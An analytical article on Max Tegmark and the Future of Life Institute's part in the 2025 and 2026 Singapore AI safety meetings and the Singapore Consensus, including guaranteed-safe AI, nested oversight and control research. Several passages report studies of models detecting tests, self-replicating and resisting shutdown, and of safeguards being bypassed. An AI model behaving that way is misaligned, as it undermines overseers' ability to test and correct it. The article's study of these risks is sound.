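# Max Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute at the Singapore Conference on AI

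## The two Singapore meetings and the roles of Tegmark and FLI

Max Tegmark is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who researches physics and AI. *Max Tegmark*, a short biography from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), credits him with more than 300 publications and with founding several non-profits, including FLI. FLI is a US organisation that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. It argues for policies in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere, makes grants and produces material for the public. Tegmark was its president at the time of the first Singapore meeting. Anthony Aguirre has since become president, and FLI's *Our people* lists Tegmark as founder and chair.

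The Singapore government brought researchers, company staff and officials together in April 2025 and May 2026 to work out which problems in AI safety research most need attention. Both meetings were called the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety (the Exchange), and each led to an edition of a report, the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. Tegmark helped plan both meetings. FLI's role as an organisation is harder to establish, and it differed between the two years.

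### The conference series and the International AI Safety Report

The first Exchange was also the second Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), a series the government began in December 2023. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, Teo (2025), the minister for digital development and information, said that the first conference had settled on 12 questions about the future of AI, many of them about governance and safety, and that the 2025 meeting would "move from questions to action". She also said that Singapore was hosting some 8,500 participants in the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference. Many AI researchers were therefore already in Singapore, which probably helps explain how a one-day meeting drew more than 100 specialists.

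The Consensus builds on the International AI Safety Report, which surveys the evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning AI systems that can perform, or adapt to, a wide range of tasks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Montreal institute MILA, chairs the report. Its 2025 edition had the backing of 33 governments and came out in time for the AI Action Summit in Paris early that year. The Consensus lists what researchers should work on, given what they know and don't know. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who produced its second edition, call it an "agenda-focused complement" to the report.

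The Consensus and the International AI Safety Report share people as well as subject matter. Bengio sat on the committee that planned the first Exchange and gave its keynote on the International AI Safety Report and the research that should follow it. Sören Mindermann, who helped coordinate the writing of the Consensus, is listed among its contributors with the International AI Safety Report as an affiliation. If the Consensus has a main predecessor, it is Bengio's report, and any account of FLI's role has to start with that report.

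### How the 2025 report took shape

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes how an Expert Planning Committee of eight people prepared a consultation draft. They drew on the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen other attempts to set priorities for the field, including ones from the AI developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the UK's AI safety institute and the US standards agency NIST. The draft then went to everyone attending the conference. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the text went through several rounds of changes. The drafters were looking for "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers".

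The meeting took place on 26 April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, officials from several governments' AI safety institutes, and academics from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Programme for SCAI 2025* (2025) lists Bengio's keynote, followed by 90 minutes on developing safe systems, an hour of breakout groups, 90 minutes on risk assessment, an hour on controlling AI after deployment, and a closing session at five.

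Those three subjects are also the three parts of the finished report. The organisers last updated the programme two days before the meeting, so the report's main divisions were very likely in place before the discussions began. This is a normal way to get a usable text out of 100 people in a day, but it gave the planning committee, which included Tegmark, more influence over the document's structure than ordinary participants had.

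The procedure Song and colleagues describe includes no vote or clause-by-clause approval. They also state that contributors spoke in their individual capacities and that the views in the report are not necessarily those of the organisations listed beside their names. A Google DeepMind or FLI affiliation in the list shows where a contributor worked and does not commit the employer to the report's views.

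Singapore released the report on 8 May 2025, the date on Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). That was twelve days after the meeting, which again suggests that most of the text existed beforehand. The organisers called the report a living document and said they would keep taking comments.

IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, the event page for the second Exchange, dates the first one to May 2025. (IMDA is the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the Singapore government agency that organised it.) That date is almost certainly wrong, because the programme, the minister's dated remarks and the report itself all point to April. Someone at the agency most likely took the month from the report's release.

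### Who held which role

The 2025 planning committee consisted of Bengio and Tegan Maharaj of MILA, Dawn Song and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and Tegmark. Tegmark also coordinated the writing with Mindermann, Stephen Casper of MIT, and two IMDA officials, Vanessa Wilfred and Wan Sie Lee. He was the only person in both groups, and he helped with both the draft sent to participants and the final text that drew on their comments. The lists don't show who wrote which passage, and with two officials of the host agency among the coordinators, he could hardly have dictated the text. Teo thanked all eight committee members by name for their "intellectual rigour in shaping our programme".

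Both lists give Tegmark's affiliation as MIT. Those listed under FLI in 2025 are Ima Bello, Mark Brakel (then FLI's director of policy) and James Petrie (who also had a post at the University of Oxford), all ordinary contributors. A reader going by affiliations alone would conclude that FLI had no part in planning the meeting or coordinating the report, although its president did both. This need not have been an attempt to hide his FLI role. Every member of that committee is listed under a university or a research institute, so MIT was the obvious choice for a professor. His FLI post was also public. A month later, a technology summit in Singapore billed him as both an MIT professor and the president of FLI, on Asia Tech x Singapore's *Professor Max Tegmark*.

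The second Exchange was more ambitious than the first, though not much larger. Bengio and colleagues date it to 18 and 19 May 2026 and again count more than 100 participants, from 13 countries. IMDA gives the start date as 17 May. Teo spoke on the 18th at what her speech's title calls the "Main Conference", so there may have been a preliminary event the day before. The new edition followed in July, along with a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, systems that can plan and act with little human oversight.

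All eight planners from 2025 returned, joined by six newcomers on a steering committee of 14. The newcomers made the committee less academic. They included Wan Sie Lee of IMDA, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety. Tegmark was now listed under FLI. He was no longer a writing coordinator, but Bello was. José Villalobos of FLI worked in the secretariat, a group with no equivalent in the 2025 list. Four more people from FLI contributed: Brakel, Petrie, Sabina Nong and Jaan Tallinn, who sits on FLI's board. This brought FLI's total to seven, including Tegmark, compared with three the year before, or four if Tegmark is counted.

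Concordia AI had a smaller role than FLI in 2025 but took on more of the organising work a year later. In 2025, Tse and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng were only contributors. In 2026, Tse was on the steering committee, Oskar Galeev was one of three lead writers, Ng was a writing coordinator and a member of the secretariat, and Jonathan Lee was also in the secretariat.

| | FLI, 2025 | FLI, 2026 | Concordia AI, 2025 | Concordia AI, 2026 |
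|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning or steering committee | Tegmark (under MIT) | Tegmark | none | Tse |
| Writing coordinators | Tegmark (under MIT) | Bello | none | Galeev (lead writer), Ng |
| Secretariat | no such list | Villalobos | no such list | Ng, Lee |
| Other contributors | Bello, Brakel, Petrie | Brakel, Nong, Petrie, Tallinn | Tse, Ng | none |

The 2026 list includes seven people from FLI and four from Concordia AI. Most of FLI's seven were ordinary contributors, whereas all four from Concordia AI had a role in running the process or writing the report. IMDA supplied four of the secretariat's seven members. Any argument that FLI steered the second edition would therefore seem to apply more strongly to Concordia AI, and more strongly still to IMDA.

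Tegmark's position may have weakened a little between 2025 and 2026, even as FLI's presence grew. In 2025 he coordinated the writing and was one of eight committee members who prepared the first draft. In 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, the steering committee, which now had 14 members, received the document for comment, along with the conference participants. The three lead writers (Casper, Mindermann and Galeev) presumably did most of the work of updating the first edition.

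### Whether FLI was a partner

Public records show no formal partnership between FLI and the Singapore government for either meeting, and no FLI funding for either. FLI can still fairly be called a "partner" in a looser sense, at least for 2026.

The official account of the first meeting, the Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025*, names IMDA as the organiser, with support from Teo's ministry, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. Neither that account nor the programme lists a partner or sponsor, so a co-organiser seems unlikely. Euronews (2025) likewise reported that Singapore's government held the conference, and described Tegmark as an MIT professor and a contributor to the report.

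WIRED went further and wrote that Tegmark "helped convene" the meeting. That is a reasonable description of a member of the committee that shaped the programme, but it doesn't show that FLI helped convene it. FLI's homepage in 2025 said only that Tegmark, identified as its president, and Brakel had "participated" in the Singapore Consensus. An advocacy group that co-organised a government conference would normally publicise its role, so this wording is some evidence that FLI had no such role, although it also understates what Tegmark did.

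The 2026 evidence is more mixed. IMDA's event page again lists no partner, and Teo's speech mentioned Tegmark but not FLI. However, the secretariat's seven members all came from IMDA, Concordia AI or FLI. Secretariat work is administrative, and people don't usually take it on just because they attended a conference. FLI must at least have been content for Villalobos to spend time on it. The contributor list doesn't show whether this involved an agreement or only an email.

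FLI's newsletters don't support the case for a partnership. *Pope Leo XIV on AI*, the issue for the month of the second Exchange, covers an Illinois safety bill, a papal encyclical and the prospect of talks between the United States and China on AI safeguards, but doesn't mention the Exchange. Neither does the next issue, *What does global governance of AI look like?*, which would have been a natural place for it. This evidence is weak because the newsletter has tens of thousands of subscribers, and FLI may have left out a technical meeting on Sentosa in favour of news that more of them would care about.

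Other organisations around the Consensus have a more visible public working relationship with IMDA. After the 2025 edition came out, Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub invited people in Singapore to a follow-up workshop they were hosting, to discuss what was working in it and what was missing. Their invitation, *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, acknowledges IMDA's support. Concordia AI's *Frontier AI Safety in 2026* advertises another IMDA-supported event in Singapore. FLI is not a named host of either event.

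One passage hints at FLI funding but doesn't confirm it. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, delivered on 18 May 2026, Teo (2026) said that the government was "encouraged by offers of funding" for research projects that the Consensus had prioritised. In the next sentence she recalled meeting Tegmark that morning. FLI does make grants, but Teo named no funder and didn't link the offers to Tegmark or FLI. The offers were also for research that would follow from the Consensus, not for the cost of the conference or the report. FLI's newsletter for that month announced more than $1.5 million in grants, but these went to 16 religious projects on AI.

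## The ideas of Tegmark and FLI in the Singapore Consensus

The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus covers technical research on general-purpose AI but not research on AI policy. It divides the field into three areas. Risk assessment means finding out how likely and how severe a harm would be. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it to that specification and checking the result. Control means monitoring a system once it is in use and intervening when it goes wrong. This structure follows the International AI Safety Report, and most of what the Consensus lists (benchmarks, outside audits, labels for AI-generated content) was standard in the field by 2025. Two neighbouring passages in the development section are more closely connected to FLI and Tegmark.

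### AGI as the overlap of three properties

One of these passages centers on a figure with three overlapping circles, which stand for autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (how many kinds of task it can take on) and intelligence (how well it does them). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the region in the middle, where a system has a high level of all three.

The figure comes from the March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, in which Aguirre (2025) reads AGI as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence". Aguirre, then FLI's executive director, discussed the essay on the Future of Life Institute Podcast. He dislikes the usual definition of AGI as "human-level" AI because people's abilities vary too much for there to be a single human level, and because an AI system can be far above people at one task and well below them at another.

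Song and colleagues explain the figure with three examples. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins, is highly intelligent in one domain but has little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawn mower has autonomy but not intelligence or generality. Both are easy to control. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have autonomy and intelligence, but they judge the risk of losing control of it to be negligible because it could do only one thing. Such a car could still kill people, but it couldn't escape human control in the way that a system with all three properties might.

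If the danger lies in the combination, removing any one property should reduce it, and Song and colleagues propose a line of research for each. Developers would avoid autonomy by training systems with little or no agency. They would avoid generality by narrowing what a system knows, for example through "unlearning", which trains a model to lose its knowledge of a dangerous subject. They would avoid high intelligence by limiting how good a system is in a given domain.

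This is a helpful way to decide which systems need the most care, but the three properties are harder to separate than they appear in the figure. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that greatly increasing one tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. Developers already turn language models into agents by wrapping them in extra software. Aguirre also points out that driving looks like a narrow task but takes broad knowledge of the world to do reliably, so the car might need to be more general than it is in the example. Song and colleagues include neither caution beside the figure. Unlearning knowledge of pathogens makes a model less useful to a terrorist but hardly less general, and it probably does little to prevent loss of control.

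The Consensus also pairs the borrowed figure with a different definition of AGI. Its glossary defines AGI as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans. Aguirre sets a much higher standard for what he calls full AGI, which must do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. A system could therefore count as AGI under the Consensus's definition but fall short of what Aguirre wants to stop.

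Aguirre asks governments to prohibit full AGI and superintelligence, at least until people understand how to control such systems and have openly decided to build them. His plan would cap the computation that goes into any AI output at 10²⁷ operations (single additions or multiplications) and the speed of a running system at 10²⁰ operations per second. Companies that built systems with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would be liable for harm even without proof of fault. In some cases, individuals could face criminal liability. Systems that lacked one of the properties could qualify for a "safe harbour" with ordinary liability, and a licensing system would follow.

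He admits that the caps would weaken over time. He cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the computation needed for the most capable models fell at the same rate, after three years a developer could match a 10²⁷-operation model with about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, well under the cap.

Song and colleagues adopt Aguirre's way of classifying AI systems but none of these measures, which would have been out of place in a report that excludes policy. They do list research on chips that could report or block what runs on them, which might help countries verify international agreements. Aguirre's caps would need such hardware, but so would much milder rules, and listing the research doesn't commit anyone to a prohibition.

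### Guaranteed safety by design

The other idea also appears in the same essay, Keep the Future Human. In *Engineering the future*, the chapter on what to build instead of AGI, Aguirre wants autonomous systems to come with guarantees that limit what they can do. He defines a guarantee as a probability that something will happen, together with a reason to believe that probability. He looks to mathematical proof for the strongest guarantees, and names Tegmark, Steve Omohundro, Bengio and David Dalrymple among those who have developed the idea.

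In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro had already argued that proof is the only path to AGI that people can be sure of controlling. Under the heading "Guaranteed safety by design", Song and colleagues describe several research programmes that aim at such guarantees, but they present this approach as one option among many. Their main reference is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Tegmark and colleagues.

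The method in that paper has three components, illustrated here with an AI system that controls an insulin pump. The specification is a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, in this case that the patient's blood sugar must never fall below a certain level. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world. Here it would consist of equations for how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise, with a range of values for whatever differs between patients. The verifier uses the world model to produce a proof that the AI system meets the specification in every case that the model allows, and other people can then check the proof.

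Where certainty is out of reach, the verifier can prove a limit on the risk instead. If π is the controller, S the specification and W the world model, it shows that

P(π violates S, given W) ≤ ε

for some small number ε, such as one in a million. The "given W" is important. If the patient takes a drug that the equations leave out, the proof is still valid and the patient may still come to harm.

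The main objection is that engineers can write down what an insulin pump should do and roughly how the body responds, but nobody knows how to do the same for a general assistant that gives medical advice, writes emails and runs code for millions of people. The assistant's specification would have to define harm in mathematical terms, and its world model would have to predict how people react to what they read.

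Dalrymple and colleagues reply that neither component has to be complete. The world model only has to cover what is relevant to the specification, and it can include explicit uncertainty. AI systems could help write both components, and people could review them. During use, a monitor could compare the world model's predictions with events and switch to a simpler, safer controller if the two diverge.

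The reply is fairly convincing for a system with a defined job, such as balancing a power grid, but much weaker for general-purpose AI, the subject of the Consensus. Song and colleagues themselves call suitable world models "challenging to construct", and later write that current methods can't give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

Another approach in the same passage is to replace part of an AI system with ordinary code. Michaud and colleagues (2024), again including Tegmark, tried this in *Opening the AI Black Box*. They trained small neural networks on 62 simple algorithmic tasks, such as adding binary numbers. Their program then reduced each network's internal activity to a finite set of states, searched for short formulas that described how the network moved from one state to the next, and wrote the result in Python. It succeeded on 32 of the tasks, including 13 that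 GPT-4 failed. A short program is far easier to verify than the network it came from.

Song and colleagues illustrate the limits of this approach with a physicist who could program a rocket to steer itself but could not write down the algorithm her brain uses to recognise her mother. They treat this partly as an advantage, because a system made of verified code would have only some of the original system's abilities. It is also a major drawback, because much of what makes language models useful is probably closer to recognising a face than to steering a rocket.

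Proofs about ordinary code are easier to produce. Aguirre writes that people can already prove simple properties of quite short programs, and that AI-powered proof software could extend this to much more complex programs and even to AI itself. One advantage is that nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a proof checker goes through every step. People still have to make sure that the theorem is the one they wanted to prove.

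Verifying AI itself is much harder than verifying ordinary code. A software library consists of instructions with exactly defined effects, so a programmer can state a property such as "never causes a memory error" in the same formal terms as the code. Someone could also prove that the software running a language model is free of memory errors. But the same proof could apply to both a harmless model and a dangerous one, because the two may differ only in their weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. To prove that a model will never help anyone build a weapon, researchers would need a mathematical definition of "help" and an account of how the weights lead to each answer, and they have neither.

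Proof looks more promising for the software around a model, because much of what needs proving there is ordinary code. Song and colleagues also suggest proving that AI-written code and the measures used to contain an AI system meet precise specifications.

### Whose ideas they were

The report cites work by Aguirre and Tegmark, but the citations don't show who added it. Tegmark is the obvious candidate because he helped prepare the draft and coordinate the writing, but he is not the only one. Bengio and Russell, who sat on the planning committee with him, also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and Dalrymple is among the report's contributors. Bengio has also proposed an AI without agency, the "Scientist AI", which would estimate whether an agent's next action might be unsafe and block it if so. Song and colleagues cite this proposal in the part on control, and it fits the research direction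 on avoiding autonomy at least as well as Aguirre's essay does.

A less prominent citation is better evidence of influence by Tegmark or his group. *The Singapore Consensus* twice cites *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a paper by Engels, Tegmark and others on nested oversight, in which a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one, which then supervises an even stronger one. The paper came out in April 2025, the month of the meeting. Tegmark and two of his co-authors contributed to the Consensus, and because the paper was so new, one of them most likely brought it into the text. In the paper's tests, oversight of a much stronger system succeeded only 9% to 52% of the time, depending on the test.

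### What changed in 2026

Bengio and colleagues kept Aguirre's figure and the three examples, though they now state that self-driving cars are outside the report's scope. They changed the research directions that follow. Under autonomy, they replaced training systems without agency with "sandboxing", which restricts what an agent can reach and alter. This is a more practical aim, given how many agents were in use by 2026, but a sandboxed agent still makes plans and pursues goals, and safety depends on the sandbox containing it. The direction on intelligence is also milder, and now mainly concerns avoiding systems more capable than the task requires.

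Guaranteed safety was cut back more. It used to have its own subsection and now has one paragraph, under verification, with a note that current methods are "not currently common or practical for frontier AI systems". The 2025 edition already had a similar caveat, so the change is more in prominence than in judgement. The overview of the development part still lists "world models with formal guarantees" among the ways to design a system, although the design section no longer discusses them.

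The heading "AGI and ASI control problem" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) has become "Controlling and evaluating highly capable AI systems". The new section leaves out the earlier passage on corrigibility, the question of whether a powerful system will let people shut it down or change its goals. It includes a warning that methods for overseeing very capable AI could also help developers build systems that humans can't reliably monitor. Nested oversight was part of a "promising approach" in 2025 and is now part of "another approach".

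Concern about loss of control did not lessen. Bengio and colleagues report that models can often detect when they are being tested, and they cite experiments on self-replication and resistance to shutdown. They also worry that developers are handing safety oversight to AI systems whose reliability nobody has verified. They write less about AGI as a future category and more about what existing systems do, most likely because there was far more to observe by then.

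The largest structural change is the addition of societal resilience as a fourth area. In 2025 it had a single paragraph at the end of the part on control. Bengio and colleagues explain that a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Participants in one competition had found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI products. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. The new area therefore includes faster repair of software flaws, screening of DNA orders and shared reporting of incidents. It also covers monitoring of AI use across society, which was previously part of the control area, and new institutions for a world with many AI agents. The companion report adds ten principles for managing agents, such as giving an agent no more access than its task requires and making sure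 people can interrupt it.

Of the two ideas from 2025, Aguirre's is to keep the most dangerous systems from existing and Tegmark's is to require proof that they are safe. People who work on resilience instead expect some of the harm to get through. The 2026 edition gives much more space to resilience and less to proof, although more FLI staff worked on it than on the first edition. That counts against the idea that FLI's larger presence gave it more control over the content.

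## Tegmark's claim that the world agrees on AI safety

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign a declaration in favour of AI that is, among other things, inclusive, safe and trustworthy. The first Singapore Consensus came out three months later, in May. Tegmark said that month that the summit had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety", and that Singapore's government had been clever to point out that they do.

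Davies reported these remarks in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, and explained that Britain and the United States had nothing against AI safety but refused to sign the declaration because it was too empty. This explanation helps Tegmark's case. It is roughly right for Britain, which complained that the text lacked practical clarity and neglected national security. It is doubtful for the United States, whose vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The summit probably did expose a real disagreement, at least over how much governments should do.

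### Why rivals might cooperate

Tegmark mostly appeals to the self-interest of companies and governments. He told Davies that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had sent people to Singapore because they wanted to share their safety concerns, and that "they don't have to share their secret sauce" to do so. He added that rival governments don't want "nuclear blow-ups" in each other's countries. (The article's text attributes this remark to Tegmark, but a pull quote credits Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. The text is more likely to be right, because the remark directly follows others by Tegmark.) He also told WIRED that Singapore was a good host because it gets along with both East and West.

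He had made a bolder version of the argument in Lisbon in November 2024. According to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI*, he said that whoever built AGI first would lose control of it, so neither the US nor the Chinese government had any reason to let its own companies try. He predicted that each government would set national safety standards to protect its own power. The two would then start talking and press other countries to sign a moratorium on AGI until someone had solved the control problem. The argument is attractive partly because neither government has to trust the other at the outset.

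Song and colleagues make a more modest claim. They use the term "areas of mutual interest" for safety research and information that developers would gain from sharing, even with competitors. Their main source is *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Five of its authors, including Bengio and Mindermann, also contributed to the 2025 Consensus, so the paper is better evidence of the thinking behind the claim than independent support for it.

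One precedent in the paper is close to Tegmark's nuclear remark. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries stood to gain from avoiding accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Both countries also kept building warheads, so an exchange like this can succeed without slowing an arms race.

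Bucknall and colleagues then ask how sharing AI safety research with a rival could backfire. It might make everyone's AI more capable, including in dangerous ways, or help the rival catch up. It might reveal other secrets, such as details of the computer networks a country depends on. A hostile partner could also plant a backdoor in software the two sides build together. For these reasons, they judge that it is easier to cooperate on verification and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations.

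Verification in their sense mostly means checking an existing claim, for example that a company used no more than a stated amount of computing power to train a model. An inspector who confirms that figure doesn't learn how to train a better model. The inspector might still learn about a data centre's chips or security, and one side could build a flaw into the verification tools and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. They also see a reason to develop them jointly, since each side is more likely to trust a method it helped design.

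Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident and rules about who must be told when one occurs. They mostly record what all parties already know, so they reveal little. The difficulty is political, because countries and companies push for standards that suit them.

Evaluations are harder to share because a good test of a dangerous ability can help someone acquire it. Testers try to get the best performance they can from a model, and their methods may work equally well outside the test. For instance, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. An attacker can also use a test of hacking skill to measure and improve a model's hacking. Tests for false or biased answers carry much less risk. Shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing cluster, has a more basic problem because a partner can use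 the same machines for harmful projects.

Song and colleagues are a little more optimistic than their source. They include certain "risk evaluations" among the promising areas, but warn that methods for eliciting dangerous capabilities could be sensitive. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that agreeing on research directions and sharing much of what researchers learn often benefits every party "at little to no competitive cost". Bucknall and colleagues support this only in part, since they found substantial risks in two of their four areas and did not set out to measure the benefits of cooperation.

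Both editions compare AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on safety information and standards. The comparison works well for incident reports. A crash makes people nervous about flying whoever built the aircraft, and Bengio and colleagues expect a few high-profile AI incidents to put people off the technology everywhere. It works less well for research that makes models both safer and more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A company that shares an improvement to this method may also help its competitors build a better product. AI also differs from airliners in that governments may well hope it will give them a lasting military advantage.

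Self-interest is therefore a good argument for measures that require little sacrifice, such as telling a rival about a newly discovered danger. Whether it justifies a greater sacrifice, such as slowing down, depends largely on how likely a government thinks disaster is. If a government expects to lose control of AGI, it has no reason to race to build it. If it puts the chance at one in a thousand, it may decide that falling behind is the greater danger, while sincerely wanting its rival to be careful.

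### Who agreed, and to what

The 2025 Consensus records no agreement on the likelihood of disaster, which counts against Tegmark's claim. Song and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report, which found that some experts consider loss of control in the next several years implausible, some consider it likely, and others think the likelihood is modest but the possible harm severe enough to deserve attention. Song and colleagues conclude that researchers need better ways to assess the risk, which people can accept whether they think the risk is high or low.

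Bengio and colleagues report a "high level of agreement among the contributors on priorities" in 2026, but concede that contributors don't all agree on how to prioritise the research objectives. Both statements can be true if people agreed on what belonged in the document and disagreed about the order. The lack of an agreed order is a significant gap in a report on priorities, because anyone with a limited budget needs to know what to fund first. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that they wrote in English and that the contributors came from only some parts of the world.

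Davies's description of the participants as "leaders from 11 countries" is misleading, because contributors spoke for themselves and not for their employers or governments. Officials from Singapore's IMDA were more careful in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, where they describe the Consensus as priorities that the experts shared and as the start of a wider dialogue.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #54* made the strongest claim about governments, reporting that every government AI safety institute had taken part, including the American one and its Chinese counterpart. The contributor list doesn't support this. It includes people from the British, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean institutes, from France's equivalent, INESIA, and from the EU's AI Office, but nobody from the US institute. The only contributor from an American public authority worked for New York City's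 technology office. The Chinese contributors came mainly from universities and research laboratories.

The newsletter could still be right about who attended. The list covers participants who contributed to the Consensus, and an American official might have attended without wanting to appear on it, especially so soon after Paris. The Center for AI Safety was also in a good position to know, because its director, Dan Hendrycks, was a contributor (the list gives his affiliation as xAI). But if an official did attend and stayed off the list, that would be poor evidence that the US government agreed with the Consensus.

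Chinese representation was broader in 2026. The new list includes staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, whereas no large Chinese technology company appeared in 2025. It also includes two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under China's industry ministry. American companies and universities were well represented in both years, but neither list includes anyone from a US government institute, and the US government would have to agree to any arrangement with China's.

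Tegmark's claim is too broad if it means that governments agree, but more defensible if it means that researchers from rival countries do. Agreement among researchers is useful even if it binds nobody. Governments that one day want to check on each other's AI projects will need methods that both sides trust, and researchers can start developing those long before anyone negotiates a treaty. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet teams worked together on ways to verify nuclear tests, and which contributed to later arms control agreements.

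It is less clear how much of this agreement was new. Bucknall and colleagues show that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers and remained so afterwards, so American and Chinese scientists were already working together before they met in Singapore. The Exchange probably added more by bringing them together with company staff and officials, who had cooperated less across the two countries.

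### The India summit and the US–China talks

Tegmark told Davies in May 2025 that he felt "much more optimistic about the next summit now than after Paris". That summit was held in New Delhi in February 2026. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) covers a session there run by AI Safety Connect, an FLI-sponsored group that holds safety discussions alongside the AI summits. Teo told the session that small states can't dictate the rules for AI built elsewhere, but can help turn science into policy. She compared this to deciding how far apart aircraft must be on a runway, which takes research, testing and simulation. For the year ahead, she wanted to update the Singapore Consensus and develop better testing tools. Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, prioritised shared incident reporting, which might grow into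 an international response centre.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI, was much gloomier than Tegmark had been. He said the main danger came from a "cut-throat race" to superintelligence inside the leading AI companies, and he called for a slowdown and more openness. He had invested early in both DeepMind and Anthropic, but thought private investors now had little influence over such companies. Everyone on the panel wanted more international coordination, but they disagreed over whether it should start with reporting incidents or with slowing down. Only incident reporting was close to anything the Consensus had recommended.

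Tegmark's argument faced a harder test in the autumn, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In July, Bengio and colleagues had urged the leaders of the AI powers to agree, out of self-interest, to share information and collaborate on research. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic went further and called on the United States and China to coordinate a slowdown in development. Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that neither leader seemed interested.

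*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), a reprint of Forlini's article, quotes a post in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On the same day, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". People in China also suspected that a slowdown was a way for the United States to keep its lead. Tegmark had forecast in 2024 that each government would hold back its own companies for fear of losing power to a machine, but two years later both governments seemed more afraid of losing ground to each other.

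They did agree on smaller steps in Washington. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), they would create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, though the summit brought "no major breakthroughs". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" as a new term for artificial intelligence, so the dialogue concerned AI in general, not just systems far beyond human ability. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, described its subject as the technology's risks and benefits. According to China's account of the talks, covered in Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026), Xi also proposed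 that the two countries work together to prevent misuse.

The Shenzhen meeting had a similar pattern. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call to keep AI under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would be broader than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. But the account rests on Bessent's description, and "involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to supervising a system that chooses its own targets. Ng's *Trump, Xi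 signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

There is little reason to credit the Singapore meetings with any of this. The American and Chinese governments had already held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, almost a year before the first Exchange, and the nuclear agreement also came before it. The talks fit the cautious version of the self-interest argument much better than the one Tegmark gave in Lisbon. An incident channel resembles the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues thought easiest for rivals to share, and neither side gives up much by having one. Days before the Washington summit, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) had argued for that kind of diplomacy in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, because the two countries weren't ready to slow down but still had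 plenty to talk about.

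## FLI's call to prohibit superintelligence and the Singapore Consensus

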